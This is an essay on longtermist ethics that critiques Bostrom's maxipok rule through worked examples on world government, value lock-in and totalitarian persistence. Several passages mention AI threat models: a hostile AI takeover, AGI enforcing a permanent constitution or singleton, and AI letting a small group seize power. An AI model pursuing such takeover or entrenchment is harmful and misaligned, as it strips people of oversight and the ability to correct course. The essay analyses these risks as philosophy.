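# Counterexamples to maxipok: trading freedom and the quality of the future for survival

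## The maxipok rule and the objection to it

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as they can for humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, and the name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome." An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe, roughly a disaster that ends humanity's future or ruins it for good. The rule matters most to longtermists, who hold that the most important feature of our biggest decisions is their effect on the far future. *Against Maxipok*, a forum post by critics of the rule, describes it as the clearest expression of a popular longtermist view that improving the long-term future amounts to reducing existential risk.

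The objection is that a society can give up too much for safety. It might lower its risk of ruin by giving up freedom, variety, or the chance to change its mind later. Someone who follows maxipok to the letter has no reason to consider those losses so long as the outcome still counts as OK. Whether the objection is fair depends a good deal on which outcomes count as OK.

### What counts as a catastrophe

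Bostrom first stated the rule in *Existential Risks* (2002). He kept it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and tightened the definitions around it. The later paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to destroy its potential for desirable development permanently and drastically.

"Intelligent life from Earth" is deliberately broader than *Homo sapiens*. It need not be a catastrophe if our descendants alter themselves so much that biologists would no longer class them as our species, and Bostrom thinks that permanently preventing all such changes might be one. "Permanent" excludes horrors from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, which he calls extremely horrible but classes as an endurable risk. "Drastic" excludes moderate losses,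 however long they last.

The 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, which means having capabilities that allow close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens | Examples from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A terrorist releases an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality |
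| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilization collapses and never recovers; a stable global regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it |
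| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials arrive |

An observer with no moral views could in principle say whether extinction or stagnation had happened, but identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about value. Bostrom calls a flaw irremediable if nobody could feasibly put it right later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. He puts no figure on "a small part". A future stuck forever at a hundredth of its potential value would presumably be dismal, while one stuck at nine tenths presumably would not, so under maxipok it would count as an OK outcome, on a par with the best future imaginable.

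### The calculation behind the rule

Bostrom's case for giving existential risk such priority starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much larger than the gap between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everyone destroys everything that would have come afterwards. Most people see it the other way round.

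Bostrom then estimates the value at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, the future could contain 10¹⁸ person-years, or at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A policy that cuts the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected value of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives. This is his cautious figure, which leaves out space settlement, for which he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of human life, and minds running on computers, for which he gives 10⁵⁴.

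The sum assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. He states most of these assumptions, which together value outcomes impersonally. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, the stakes are closer to the eight billion people alive today, and the same policy is worth something like eighty lives.

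The figure of 10⁸ also depends on humanity surviving for the full billion years once it is past the danger. If every later century carried a 1% chance of extinction, the expected future would last about a hundred centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10¹¹ lives, and removing 10⁻⁸ of this century's risk would be worth about a thousand of them. Bostrom does have reasons to expect risk to fall. He thinks ruin after technological maturity is probably unlikely, because few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, civilization would have superintelligent advice, and space colonies would prevent any single disaster from reaching everyone. However, the figure of 10⁸ counts only lives on Earth, so it excludes those colonies.

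Even if the sum is right, it does not fully support the rule. The huge multiplier is the number of future lives, and it applies to anything that affects all of them. A policy that permanently lowered the average worth of those 10¹⁶ lives by a millionth of one percent would also lose 10⁸ lives' worth of value. Beckstead (2013) made the general point early, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but denied that Bostrom's argument singles out existential risk reduction as the best way to protect it, because a much broader class of actions may affect that potential.

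### How far Bostrom commits himself

In both papers, Bostrom calls maxipok at best a rule of thumb and a prima facie suggestion, meaning one that holds unless weightier considerations oppose it. He denies that it has absolute validity, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. The 2013 version also restricts it to action out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He argues that the rule is useful for setting priorities because altruism is scarce and too much of it goes to projects that feel good but achieve little. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, because one might prevent another that was worse and otherwise certain to happen.

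These qualifications raise the question of whether the rule can have counterexamples at all. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that the post made a category mistake in calling maxipok "false", because a heuristic has no truth value and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might have used. The commenter distinguished this heuristic from a claim that can be false, which they called strong maxipok. It holds that nearly all impartial consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results for everyone) should take the rule as their guiding principle. The commenter added that Bostrom sometimes writes as though he held the strong claim.

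This seems right, and it sets the standard a counterexample has to meet. A single contrived exception does little damage to a rule of thumb, but a recurring kind of exception does much more, especially when the stakes are very high, because those are the decisions people want the rule for. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the longer paper that the forum post summarizes, therefore targets a more exact claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action near the top on overall impact is also close to the top on reducing existential risk. The commenter doubted that Bostrom would have endorsed a claim that strong.

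There is some evidence that Bostrom takes this priority a long way. In the 2002 paper, he imagines that a laboratory has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, that self-replicating weapons will be much easier to make than defences against them, and that some states refuse to join a system of controls. He writes that if persuasion fails, preventing the destruction of humankind overrides the usual prohibition on violating a nation's sovereignty, and that using force would be a responsibility, not just an option. He limits the force to what the aim requires and suggests compensating the people of the offending country. Still, the phrase "a rule of thumb for impersonal action" may sound milder than what he thought the rule could justify in an emergency.

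### Maxipok and the survival-only rule

Many complaints about maxipok are really about a simpler principle, the survival-only rule, which counts human extinction as the only failure. As *Beyond Existential Risk* puts it, extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe. A stable global tyranny from which humanity never escapes would be a catastrophe without extinction, and so would a future in which a hostile artificial intelligence takes over and keeps some humans alive much as we keep giant pandas. Conversely, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without catastrophe because its descendants had become something different and better. The paper also defines a variant, Max-PS, which tells altruists to maximize the chance that human-originating civilization survives. A civilization of machines that had killed off its makers would satisfy Max-PS, though not a rule about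 the survival of humans.

Writers often confuse the two. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 article on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observed that writers use "existential risk" more often to mean human extinction than in Bostrom's sense. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats a definition based on extinction and one based on lost potential as separate options. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of Bostrom, quotes his full definition, including the clause about permanently curtailed potential, but then describes the risks he excludes as those that cause mass suffering without leading to human extinction. Bostrom's definition does cover some of these risks, since a lasting global tyranny could qualify even if humanity survived. Part of the chapter's complaint still holds, because mass suffering that ends, and from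 which humanity recovers, is not an existential risk under either definition.

So critics are wrong to say that maxipok would favor a permanent police state as long as it kept everyone alive. Bostrom says in a note that monitoring the whole world's population without adequate safeguards would create "very significant existential risks" of its own, through stagnation or flawed realization under a repressive regime. He would also count it as permanent stagnation if humanity renounced advanced technology forever, even if it survived for a very long time.

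The wider definition also brings commitments that the survival-only rule lacks. *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (philosophytorres, 2017) argues that it could. By one reader's summary, the worry was that settling space would lead to wars between distant civilizations and to enormous suffering. That reader objected that maxipok was mostly about preventing total extinction. The reply in the thread was that avoiding existential catastrophe means reaching technological maturity, which seems to require expansion into space. Bostrom's text more or less supports the reply, though he says a mature civilization need only be able to do such things. Still, a follower of maxipok must want humanity to acquire that capability, with whatever dangers come with it, while someone who cares only about survival need not.

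### The form of a counterexample

A counterexample to maxipok is a choice between two options. Option A has the higher probability of an OK outcome, so maxipok favors it, but option B seems better or A seems impermissible.

B can be better even though its probability of an OK outcome is lower. Let *p* be that probability and *v* the average value of the future if the outcome is OK, and count a catastrophe as zero. The expected value of an option is then *p* × *v*, but maxipok ranks options by *p* alone. Suppose A has *p* = 0.90 and *v* = 90, while B has *p* = 0.85 and *v* = 100. Maxipok favours A, although A's expected value is 81 and B's is 85. In general, B has the higher expected value whenever it raises *v* by a larger factor than A raises *p*. Defenders of the rule can reply that *v* hardly varies in practice. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom himself said that the concept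 of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they do, choices like the one between A and B seldom arise.

Cases in which A seems impermissible rest on the idea that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, so they need no claim that B has the higher expected value. A limit of this kind on the permissible means to a goal is called a side constraint, and it bears on whether we may harm innocent people to prevent extinction. Such cases do not contradict Bostrom, who conceded that there are other moral ends, and Beckstead likewise set aside deontological considerations, those of duty and rights, when discussing these arguments. They do affect how much the rule can settle by itself. A choice in which B is simply better is a bigger problem for Bostrom, because it challenges the rule even when the only aim is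 impersonal good.

A may give up some of the future's quality. The loss must be large enough to outweigh the gain in safety but not so drastic that it counts as a catastrophe, which maxipok already forbids. Bostrom's own reasoning is somewhat strained here. He counts flawed realizations as catastrophes because small persistent inefficiencies add up to enormous losses over astronomical spans of time, and the same consideration would seem to apply to inefficiencies too mild to count as dismal.

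The loss may instead fall on people alive today, whose freedom or rights A takes away. Their suffering is real even if it is temporary, but a few decades of it weighs almost nothing against 10¹⁶ lives. If the oppression ends, it matters under maxipok only through its effects on later risk.

The remaining possibility is that A destroys humanity's ability to correct its mistakes, which concerns Bostrom a great deal. He says we may be confused about what is valuable, so there is great option value in keeping the ability to recognize value and steer the future accordingly. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and points out that even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that looked like the best one available. Anyone who fixes values permanently for the sake of safety takes a similar gamble, because whether the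 outcome is OK then depends on how good those values are, which nobody can fully check beforehand. The cases that follow combine these losses in different ways, beginning with a world government that removes a risk of extinction and leaves every later century somewhat worse.

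## A world government that costs 5% of the future

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a thought experiment called Strong World Government, in which small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments must decide whether to form a single strong government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all later times. Both percentages are assumed for the sake of the thought experiment. A follower of maxipok has to choose the government, and MacAskill and Assadi think this is the worse choice.

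### The arithmetic

To show what goes wrong, they split the effect of any action into two parts. They compare the action with a baseline in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money at stake. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the action. Counting a catastrophe as worth nothing, the action's gain in expected value is

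(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The part before the middle plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The baseline is the world without the government, and we assume for now that bioterrorism is the only danger. Then *P*₀ is 0.99 and *K*₀ is *K*. With the government, *P*₁ is 1 and *K*₁ is 0.95*K*. The existential impact is 0.01 × *K*, a gain of 0.01*K*. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95*K* − *K*), a loss of 0.05*K*, so the net effect is a loss of 0.04*K*. Someone who follows maxipok to the letter would still choose the government, because they compare only the probabilities, 1 and 0.99.

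The same calculation works for any figures. If a government removes a risk *r* completely but lowers the value of the future by a proportion *d*, the choice is between (1 − *d*)*K* with it and (1 − *r*)*K* without it. Maxipok gives the wrong answer whenever *d* is larger than *r*. Other risks don't affect the comparison if the government leaves them unchanged, because they reduce both values by the same proportion. *K* cancels too, so although Bostrom's case for giving existential risk priority depends on the enormous number of future lives, that number doesn't affect which option is better here. It only affects how much we lose by choosing the worse one. On his cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives, forming the government would lose the equivalent of 4 × 10¹⁴ of them.

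The details of the government's constitution matter a lot on this accounting. A reform that cut the permanent loss from 5% to 4% would be worth 0.01*K*, as much as eliminating the extinction risk. Under maxipok, the reform has no value unless it also changes the chance of catastrophe.

The form of the loss also matters. MacAskill and Assadi describe a moderate loss that is certain to happen, but an expected loss of 5% could also come from a 5% chance that the government becomes a tyranny so bad that the future is nearly worthless. That would be an existential catastrophe, so *P*₁ would fall to 0.95 and maxipok would reject the government. If just over a fifth of the expected loss came from this risk, the government would add more existential risk than it removed. A real world government would presumably involve both kinds of loss. The counterexample therefore needs a regime that does lasting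 harm but is very unlikely to become disastrous, which may be an unusual combination.

### How long the danger lasts

The case weighs a 5% loss of value in every later century against a risk that lasts only one century. It's not obvious why the danger would go away after a hundred years without the government. If the 1% risk instead recurs in each of the next *n* centuries, and most of the future's value comes after that, the chance of getting through without the government is 0.99ⁿ. With the government, humanity is sure to get through but keeps only 95% of the value.

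| Centuries of 1% risk | Expected value without the government | Expected value with it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990*K* | 0.95*K* | No government |
| 5 | 0.951*K* | 0.95*K* | No government, barely |
| 6 | 0.941*K* | 0.95*K* | Government |
| 10 | 0.904*K* | 0.95*K* | Government |
| 50 | 0.605*K* | 0.95*K* | Government |

Maxipok gives the right answer from the sixth century on. That point would come at the 52nd century if the risk were 0.1% per century, and at the 23rd if the risk were 1% and the government reduced the future's value by 20%. If the danger never ended, the government would eventually be the better choice unless it destroyed all of the future's value, at least if it removed the only serious threat.

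A weakness of the example is that it counts the government's costs at all later times but its benefits for only a hundred years. This seems lopsided, since a government that can hold down the value of civilization forever can presumably suppress bioterrorism forever too. The verdict holds only if something other than a world government ends the threat within about five centuries.

Many people who worry about existential risk think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then falls to a very low level if we survive. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of this idea, starts *High risk, low reward* with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, so that the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century,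 and nearly a thousand times as much if it is 0.1%. He concludes that high estimates of present risk support an overwhelming priority on reducing it only if the risk soon drops.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a drop in risk inconclusive. Some people hope humanity will become wise enough to manage its technology, but he says they give few details about why wisdom would grow so much or how it would cut risk many times over. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk is close to zero. But consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology, and the result assumes that societies allocate resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would protect us much from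 an engineered pandemic. He also notes that the risk of bioterrorism grows with our ability to synthesize and distribute biological materials. If so, the 1% risk is at least as likely to recur as to disappear.

Thorstad also doubts that greater unity would end the danger. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, where each nation now cares mainly about its own. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each decision-maker cares about by at most twenty, which he thinks is orders of magnitude too little. However, his argument concerns how much a united humanity would want to reduce risk. Strong World Government reduces risk mainly by controlling citizens, which might work even if its rulers were no more far-sighted than ours. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence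 could put civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, so he leaves open the route most relevant here.

Whether persistent danger favours the government depends on which dangers persist. Suppose the government could abolish bioterrorism forever but do nothing about other risks. If those risks came to 0.1% per century, then on Thorstad's model the future would be worth about 949 centuries with the government and about 90 without it. If they came to 20% per century, the figures would be about 3.80 with the government and 3.81 without, because humanity couldn't expect to last long in either case, and permanently removing a 1% threat wouldn't quite make up for a 5% loss. The case for the government is therefore strongest if bioterrorism is one of the few serious dangers left, or if the government can suppress most of the others as well.

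Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still control risk millions of years from now. If he is right, a world government would do both less good and less harm, since one that collapsed after a few centuries would stop protecting people and stop making their lives worse. MacAskill and Assadi reply to the general worry that institutions won't last by arguing that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely.

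If the danger really were confined to this century, the nations would have a better option than the two on offer, which is to form the government for a hundred years and then dissolve it. MacAskill and Assadi recommend something similar for major treaties, which they think should require later generations to reauthorize them. Ignoring the loss during the first century, a temporary government is worth *K* if it dissolves on schedule and 0.95*K* if it refuses and stays forever. It beats having no government so long as the chance of its refusing is below 20%. It's hard to be confident of that, because a government strong enough to stamp out bioterrorism may also be strong enough to stay in power. Maxipok gives no reason to insist on a clause requiring the government to dissolve, which seems damaging to the rule. Both governments remove the same risk, so maxipok rates them equally unless staying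 in power would itself threaten catastrophe.

### Whether one case refutes the rule

MacAskill and Assadi argue against the claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, a near-best action overall is also "close-to-near-best" on existential impact. For example, near-best could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible overall impact, and close-to-near-best could mean 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

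Their example violates this claim. Suppose the merger will go ahead unless someone blocks it, which makes the governed world the baseline. Blocking it has an existential impact of (0.99 − 1) × 0.95*K*, which is −0.0095*K*, and a trajectory impact of 0.99 × (*K* − 0.95*K*), which is +0.0495*K*. The total is +0.04*K*. Blocking the merger is therefore the best action overall, even though it makes existential catastrophe more likely and doing nothing would not. The claim is supposed to hold in all of the highest-stakes decisions, so this one exception makes it false.

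However, the exception has to be a decision that somebody actually faces, with all the available options included. Suppose that better vaccines and early detection could cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% without making the future any worse. They would be worth 0.009*K* compared with the world without the government, making them the best choice. They would also achieve 90% of the government's existential impact, which passes the 88% test, so the precise form of maxipok would hold. If they could cut the risk only to 0.2%, they would still be the best choice but would achieve just 80% of that impact, and the precise claim would fail. The example is therefore a counterexample to the precise claim only if no harmless alternative is nearly as safe as the government.

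MacAskill and Assadi offer the example as an illustration, and most of their paper is about whether decisions like it are likely. They think that events which make some values or institutions effectively permanent are at least as likely this century as extinction. They suggest that longtermists should work on any decision that could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%, which they call a "grand challenge". Strong World Government would easily qualify, since the loss is 5% and the risk is 1%.

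### Futures that are nearly all or nothing

A permanent 5% loss could hardly happen if futures fell sharply into very good and very bad ones, the condition under which Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk most useful. Dichotomy, MacAskill and Assadi's name for a strict version of this view, holds that nothing we do can produce a future in between. It could be true if decent societies eventually converge on a near-best form, if value has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would approach, or if the best uses of resources are so much better than the others that only futures devoted to them count for much. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. Some might put their share to the best use while others wasted theirs, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group controlled. Even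 a small increase in the share held by people with better values would then improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

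## Locking in values or rulers early

In Strong World Government, the nations know that they are giving up 5% of the future's value. The decision is harder when a proposal would permanently settle who rules, or which values guide the future, before anyone can tell how good those rulers or values are. An event that makes certain values, institutions or holders of power effectively permanent is usually called a lock-in. If an early lock-in makes catastrophe less likely and the resulting future still counts as OK, maxipok favours it, however much better a later choice might have been.

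### The case for a singleton

People who favour early lock-in can argue that a divided world is dangerous in ways that a united one isn't. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might qualify, because if enough people followed one that told them to favour its other followers, and they could check who complied, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join.

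A singleton could solve coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent powers compete. Arms races are costly even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. Bostrom also mentions a race to colonize space, which in a model by the economist Robin Hanson wastes resources that everyone could have used. A singleton formed in advance might prevent a single state or elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm everyone else. If competition were pushing human evolution towards something dreadful, a singleton could also change which traits succeed.

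Little of this requires admirable values. A ruler with dull tastes and no interest in justice still has good reason to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, since either could end the regime. Such a ruler wouldn't have to manage everything. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, and that people hardly notice from day to day. If a ruler with mediocre values can provide most of the available safety, it may seem reckless to hold out for better values while the arms races go on.

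Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, city-states and nations. If he is right, the main choices are when it forms and what it values.

Bostrom also gives the main argument against hurrying, which is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilization at once. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration, adopt ideas from its neighbours, or fall to a stronger rival, and its citizens can see that other societies do better. A singleton has no outside rivals to correct it, although a good one might preserve a variety of societies within its borders. Bostrom also notes that trying to create a singleton by force in a world with several strong powers could be costly and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one sometimes could be too.

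### How a regime could become permanent

No government has lasted forever, so anyone worried about lock-in needs to explain why a future one might. The economist Bryan Caplan supplied part of that explanation in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to remake human behaviour through a single ideology and police terror, ended because such regimes can't last or because their rulers made avoidable mistakes.

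Caplan thinks totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China could have lasted much longer. The Nazis faced no serious internal opposition and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. The Soviet Union and China softened under new leaders, and Caplan rejects the usual explanation that their systems had proved unworkable. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the regimes changed because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. This is plausible, but Caplan admits that the sample is very small, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

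Caplan argues that a regime that wants to last has to control who comes next. Past regimes struggled to do this because party elites could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, so they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea did, but then it would stop learning from others and fall behind, until foreign powers could remove it at little risk to themselves. A world government would avoid this problem because its elites would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might help it last, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid all change that threatens the regime."

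He doubts that better surveillance would make much difference. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the people who threatened the system were sceptics hiding inside the party. He thinks brain scans or genetic tests that could identify those sceptics would matter more, as would drugs that made the population docile. A leader who never aged would hardly face the problem of succession. Bostrom puts more weight on surveillance, but he counts reliable lie detection as surveillance, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

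Caplan notes that merely authoritarian governments, which demand obedience without trying to transform everyone, have a much milder form of this problem. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so contact with the outside world only slightly demoralizes their officials. This is awkward for maxipok because the regimes that last most easily may be the mediocre ones, and a permanently mediocre regime is the kind of outcome the rule is most likely to count as OK.

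Advanced AI could remove the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values far into the future. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

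*Beyond Existential Risk* explains why machines would be better than people at preserving a set of values. A digital agent can make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and reload its original version to check whether its goals have changed. A constitution enforced by such agents wouldn't depend on persuading each new generation of officials to believe in it. The same system could protect a liberal republic or a tyranny. It would also preserve the founders' mistakes just as faithfully, including any mistake in how they specified their goals.

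This argument shows that lock-in may be possible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, discussed the problem in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. He called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later worked on the idea with Finnveden and Shulman, which partly fills the gap. The argument is still about what would be feasible with a technology that nobody had built.

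Some lock-ins wouldn't need a singleton. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel's definition requires an AGI singleton whose values don't change over time, but MacAskill and Assadi use the term more broadly. They think a group holding a star system could probably defend it even against a much richer attacker, because of the distances involved and because the group could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources at stake. Whoever first received each part of space might then keep it indefinitely, and their values might persist there too.

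### Seizing power with AI

A ruler whom nobody chose may lock in the future. Bostrom thinks an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. Caplan finds it highly implausible, given modern communications, that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to take over. Bostrom also suggested to Caplan, in correspondence, that a democratic world government might protect us from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan disagreed. He expects any world government to begin democratically and thinks there is at least a modest probability that it would then turn totalitarian.

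A country or company might gain lasting control without keeping its technology secret for long. In *How to make the future better* (2025), MacAskill points out that the first to grab unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological advantage into a permanent material one. It could, for example, gain a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and then outgrow its rivals without attacking them. A rival who copied the technology a few years later might still be too late, so Caplan's reply holds only if rivals copy a breakthrough faster than the leader can exploit it.

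AI might also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a dictator needs. Today, soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, and a coup usually fails if enough of them do. If machines did those jobs and obeyed a small group, that group would need to persuade far fewer people.

A seizure of power wouldn't have to be secure at first. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who initially holds power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another twenty and reaches AGI within them, which makes the dictatorship permanent. This complicates Bostrom's distinction between horrors that humanity could recover from and those it couldn't. His example of an endurable disaster was a brutal regime that lasted a decade, but whether it would be endurable depends on what technology arrives during that decade.

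Efforts to prevent catastrophe could help somebody lock in their rule. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that stopping people from misusing powerful technologies may require global monitoring and enforcement, and that totalitarians could capture the institutions that do it. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this particularly likely, because a regime trying to lock itself in would have to overcome serious technical problems and the resistance of its citizens and the rest of the world. That resistance would be weaker if a world government already existed.

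### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
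| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan says that answering the question involves a lot of guesswork, and he offers these numbers to make disagreement clearer. They are consistent with each other. If unification brings a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism and the overall chance is only 5%, then Caplan must think the chance of the world uniting within a thousand years is at most 20%. His estimate rises from 0.1% without unification to 25% with it, which makes political unity by far the most important factor in the table.

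If the 25% is even roughly right, a strong world government could fail by maxipok's own standard. A regime that lasts a thousand years isn't necessarily permanent, so it would not always be an existential catastrophe. But if one in twenty-five of these regimes were permanent and ruinous, unifying the world would add about 1% of existential risk, as much as the bioterrorism risk that Strong World Government removes. Caplan allows that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he doubts this is often true, since few problems in the last century turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed.

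He also raises the possibility that eternal totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. Under maxipok, both outcomes count equally as failures. A policy that replaced a 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of eternal tyranny would leave the probability of an OK outcome unchanged, even if it made the prospect much worse. So it seems unwise to judge candidates for permanent power only by whether they raise that probability, whatever one thinks about mediocre futures.

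It's also unclear whether a permanent ruler would be good at keeping humanity alive. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters, because people under them are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such governments are sometimes better at dealing with dangers they take seriously, because they can mobilize resources by force, but an unforeseen danger may leave no time for that.

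### The value of waiting

Suppose, though, that early lock-in is safer. As an illustration, if humanity settles its values now, it has a 99% chance of surviving, and the future will be worth 60% of the best possible one. If it waits, it has a 95% chance of surviving and, if it survives, an even chance of settling on values that achieve 90% or 60% of the best possible future.

The expected value of locking in now is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. The average value after waiting is 0.75, so the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, about a fifth higher. Waiting is better if the chance of surviving the wait is above 0.594/0.75, or roughly 79%. Someone who follows maxipok and counts a 60% future as OK will lock in anyway, because doing so raises the chance of survival from 95% to 99%.

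They could avoid this by counting a 60% future as a catastrophe. Then locking in would have no chance of an OK outcome, waiting would have a 47.5% chance, and maxipok would recommend waiting. But that recommendation would depend heavily on where they set one threshold. Bostrom reserves the word "dismal" for futures that achieve only a small part of what was possible, and 60% is hard to describe as a small part.

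Waiting can be worthwhile here even if improvement is unlikely. If the chance of reaching 90% were only one in ten, the average value after waiting would be 0.63 and the expected value about 0.599, still slightly better than locking in. But this is mostly because the example assumes that waiting can't leave humanity with anything worse than 60%, an assumption that supporters of early lock-in would dispute.

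They worry that while decent but unimaginative people hesitate, someone worse will take power and lock in something worse. Suppose there is some chance that a regime worth 30% of the best future takes over during the wait, and that otherwise the even chance of 90% or 60% still applies. Locking in now is better if the chance of a takeover is above about 28%, or above about 17% if the future under that regime would be worthless. These probabilities are high but not absurd for someone who sees several ambitious dictators close to a decisive technology. Early lock-in could then be right on expected value, and maxipok would favor it for a defensible reason.

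Values can also get worse without a coup, since a later generation might be more selfish or more fanatical than ours. If we were confident that our values were unusually good, we would have some reason to keep our descendants from changing them.

Any faction can use this argument to justify acting first, since each thinks its own values are better than its rivals'. If several are persuaded, they will race to lock in their values, and the race may cause the kind of conflict that a singleton was supposed to end. In the example, an attempt at lock-in that added more than four percentage points of catastrophe risk would be worse than waiting, even by maxipok's standard. The argument therefore seems strongest for a group that already holds overwhelming power, but such a group also has the least need to hurry.

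### The long reflection

Some longtermists hope to gain safety without locking in values or rulers early. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's (2020) *Quotes about the long reflection*, includes the question of whether civilization should dedicate a long period to working out what is ultimately of value before it makes irreversible decisions of immense importance, such as whether to try to spread to the stars. The philosopher Toby Ord places this "long reflection" second of three stages, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*. Humanity first reaches existential security by drastically reducing existential risk, then it reflects, and only then does it fulfil its potential.

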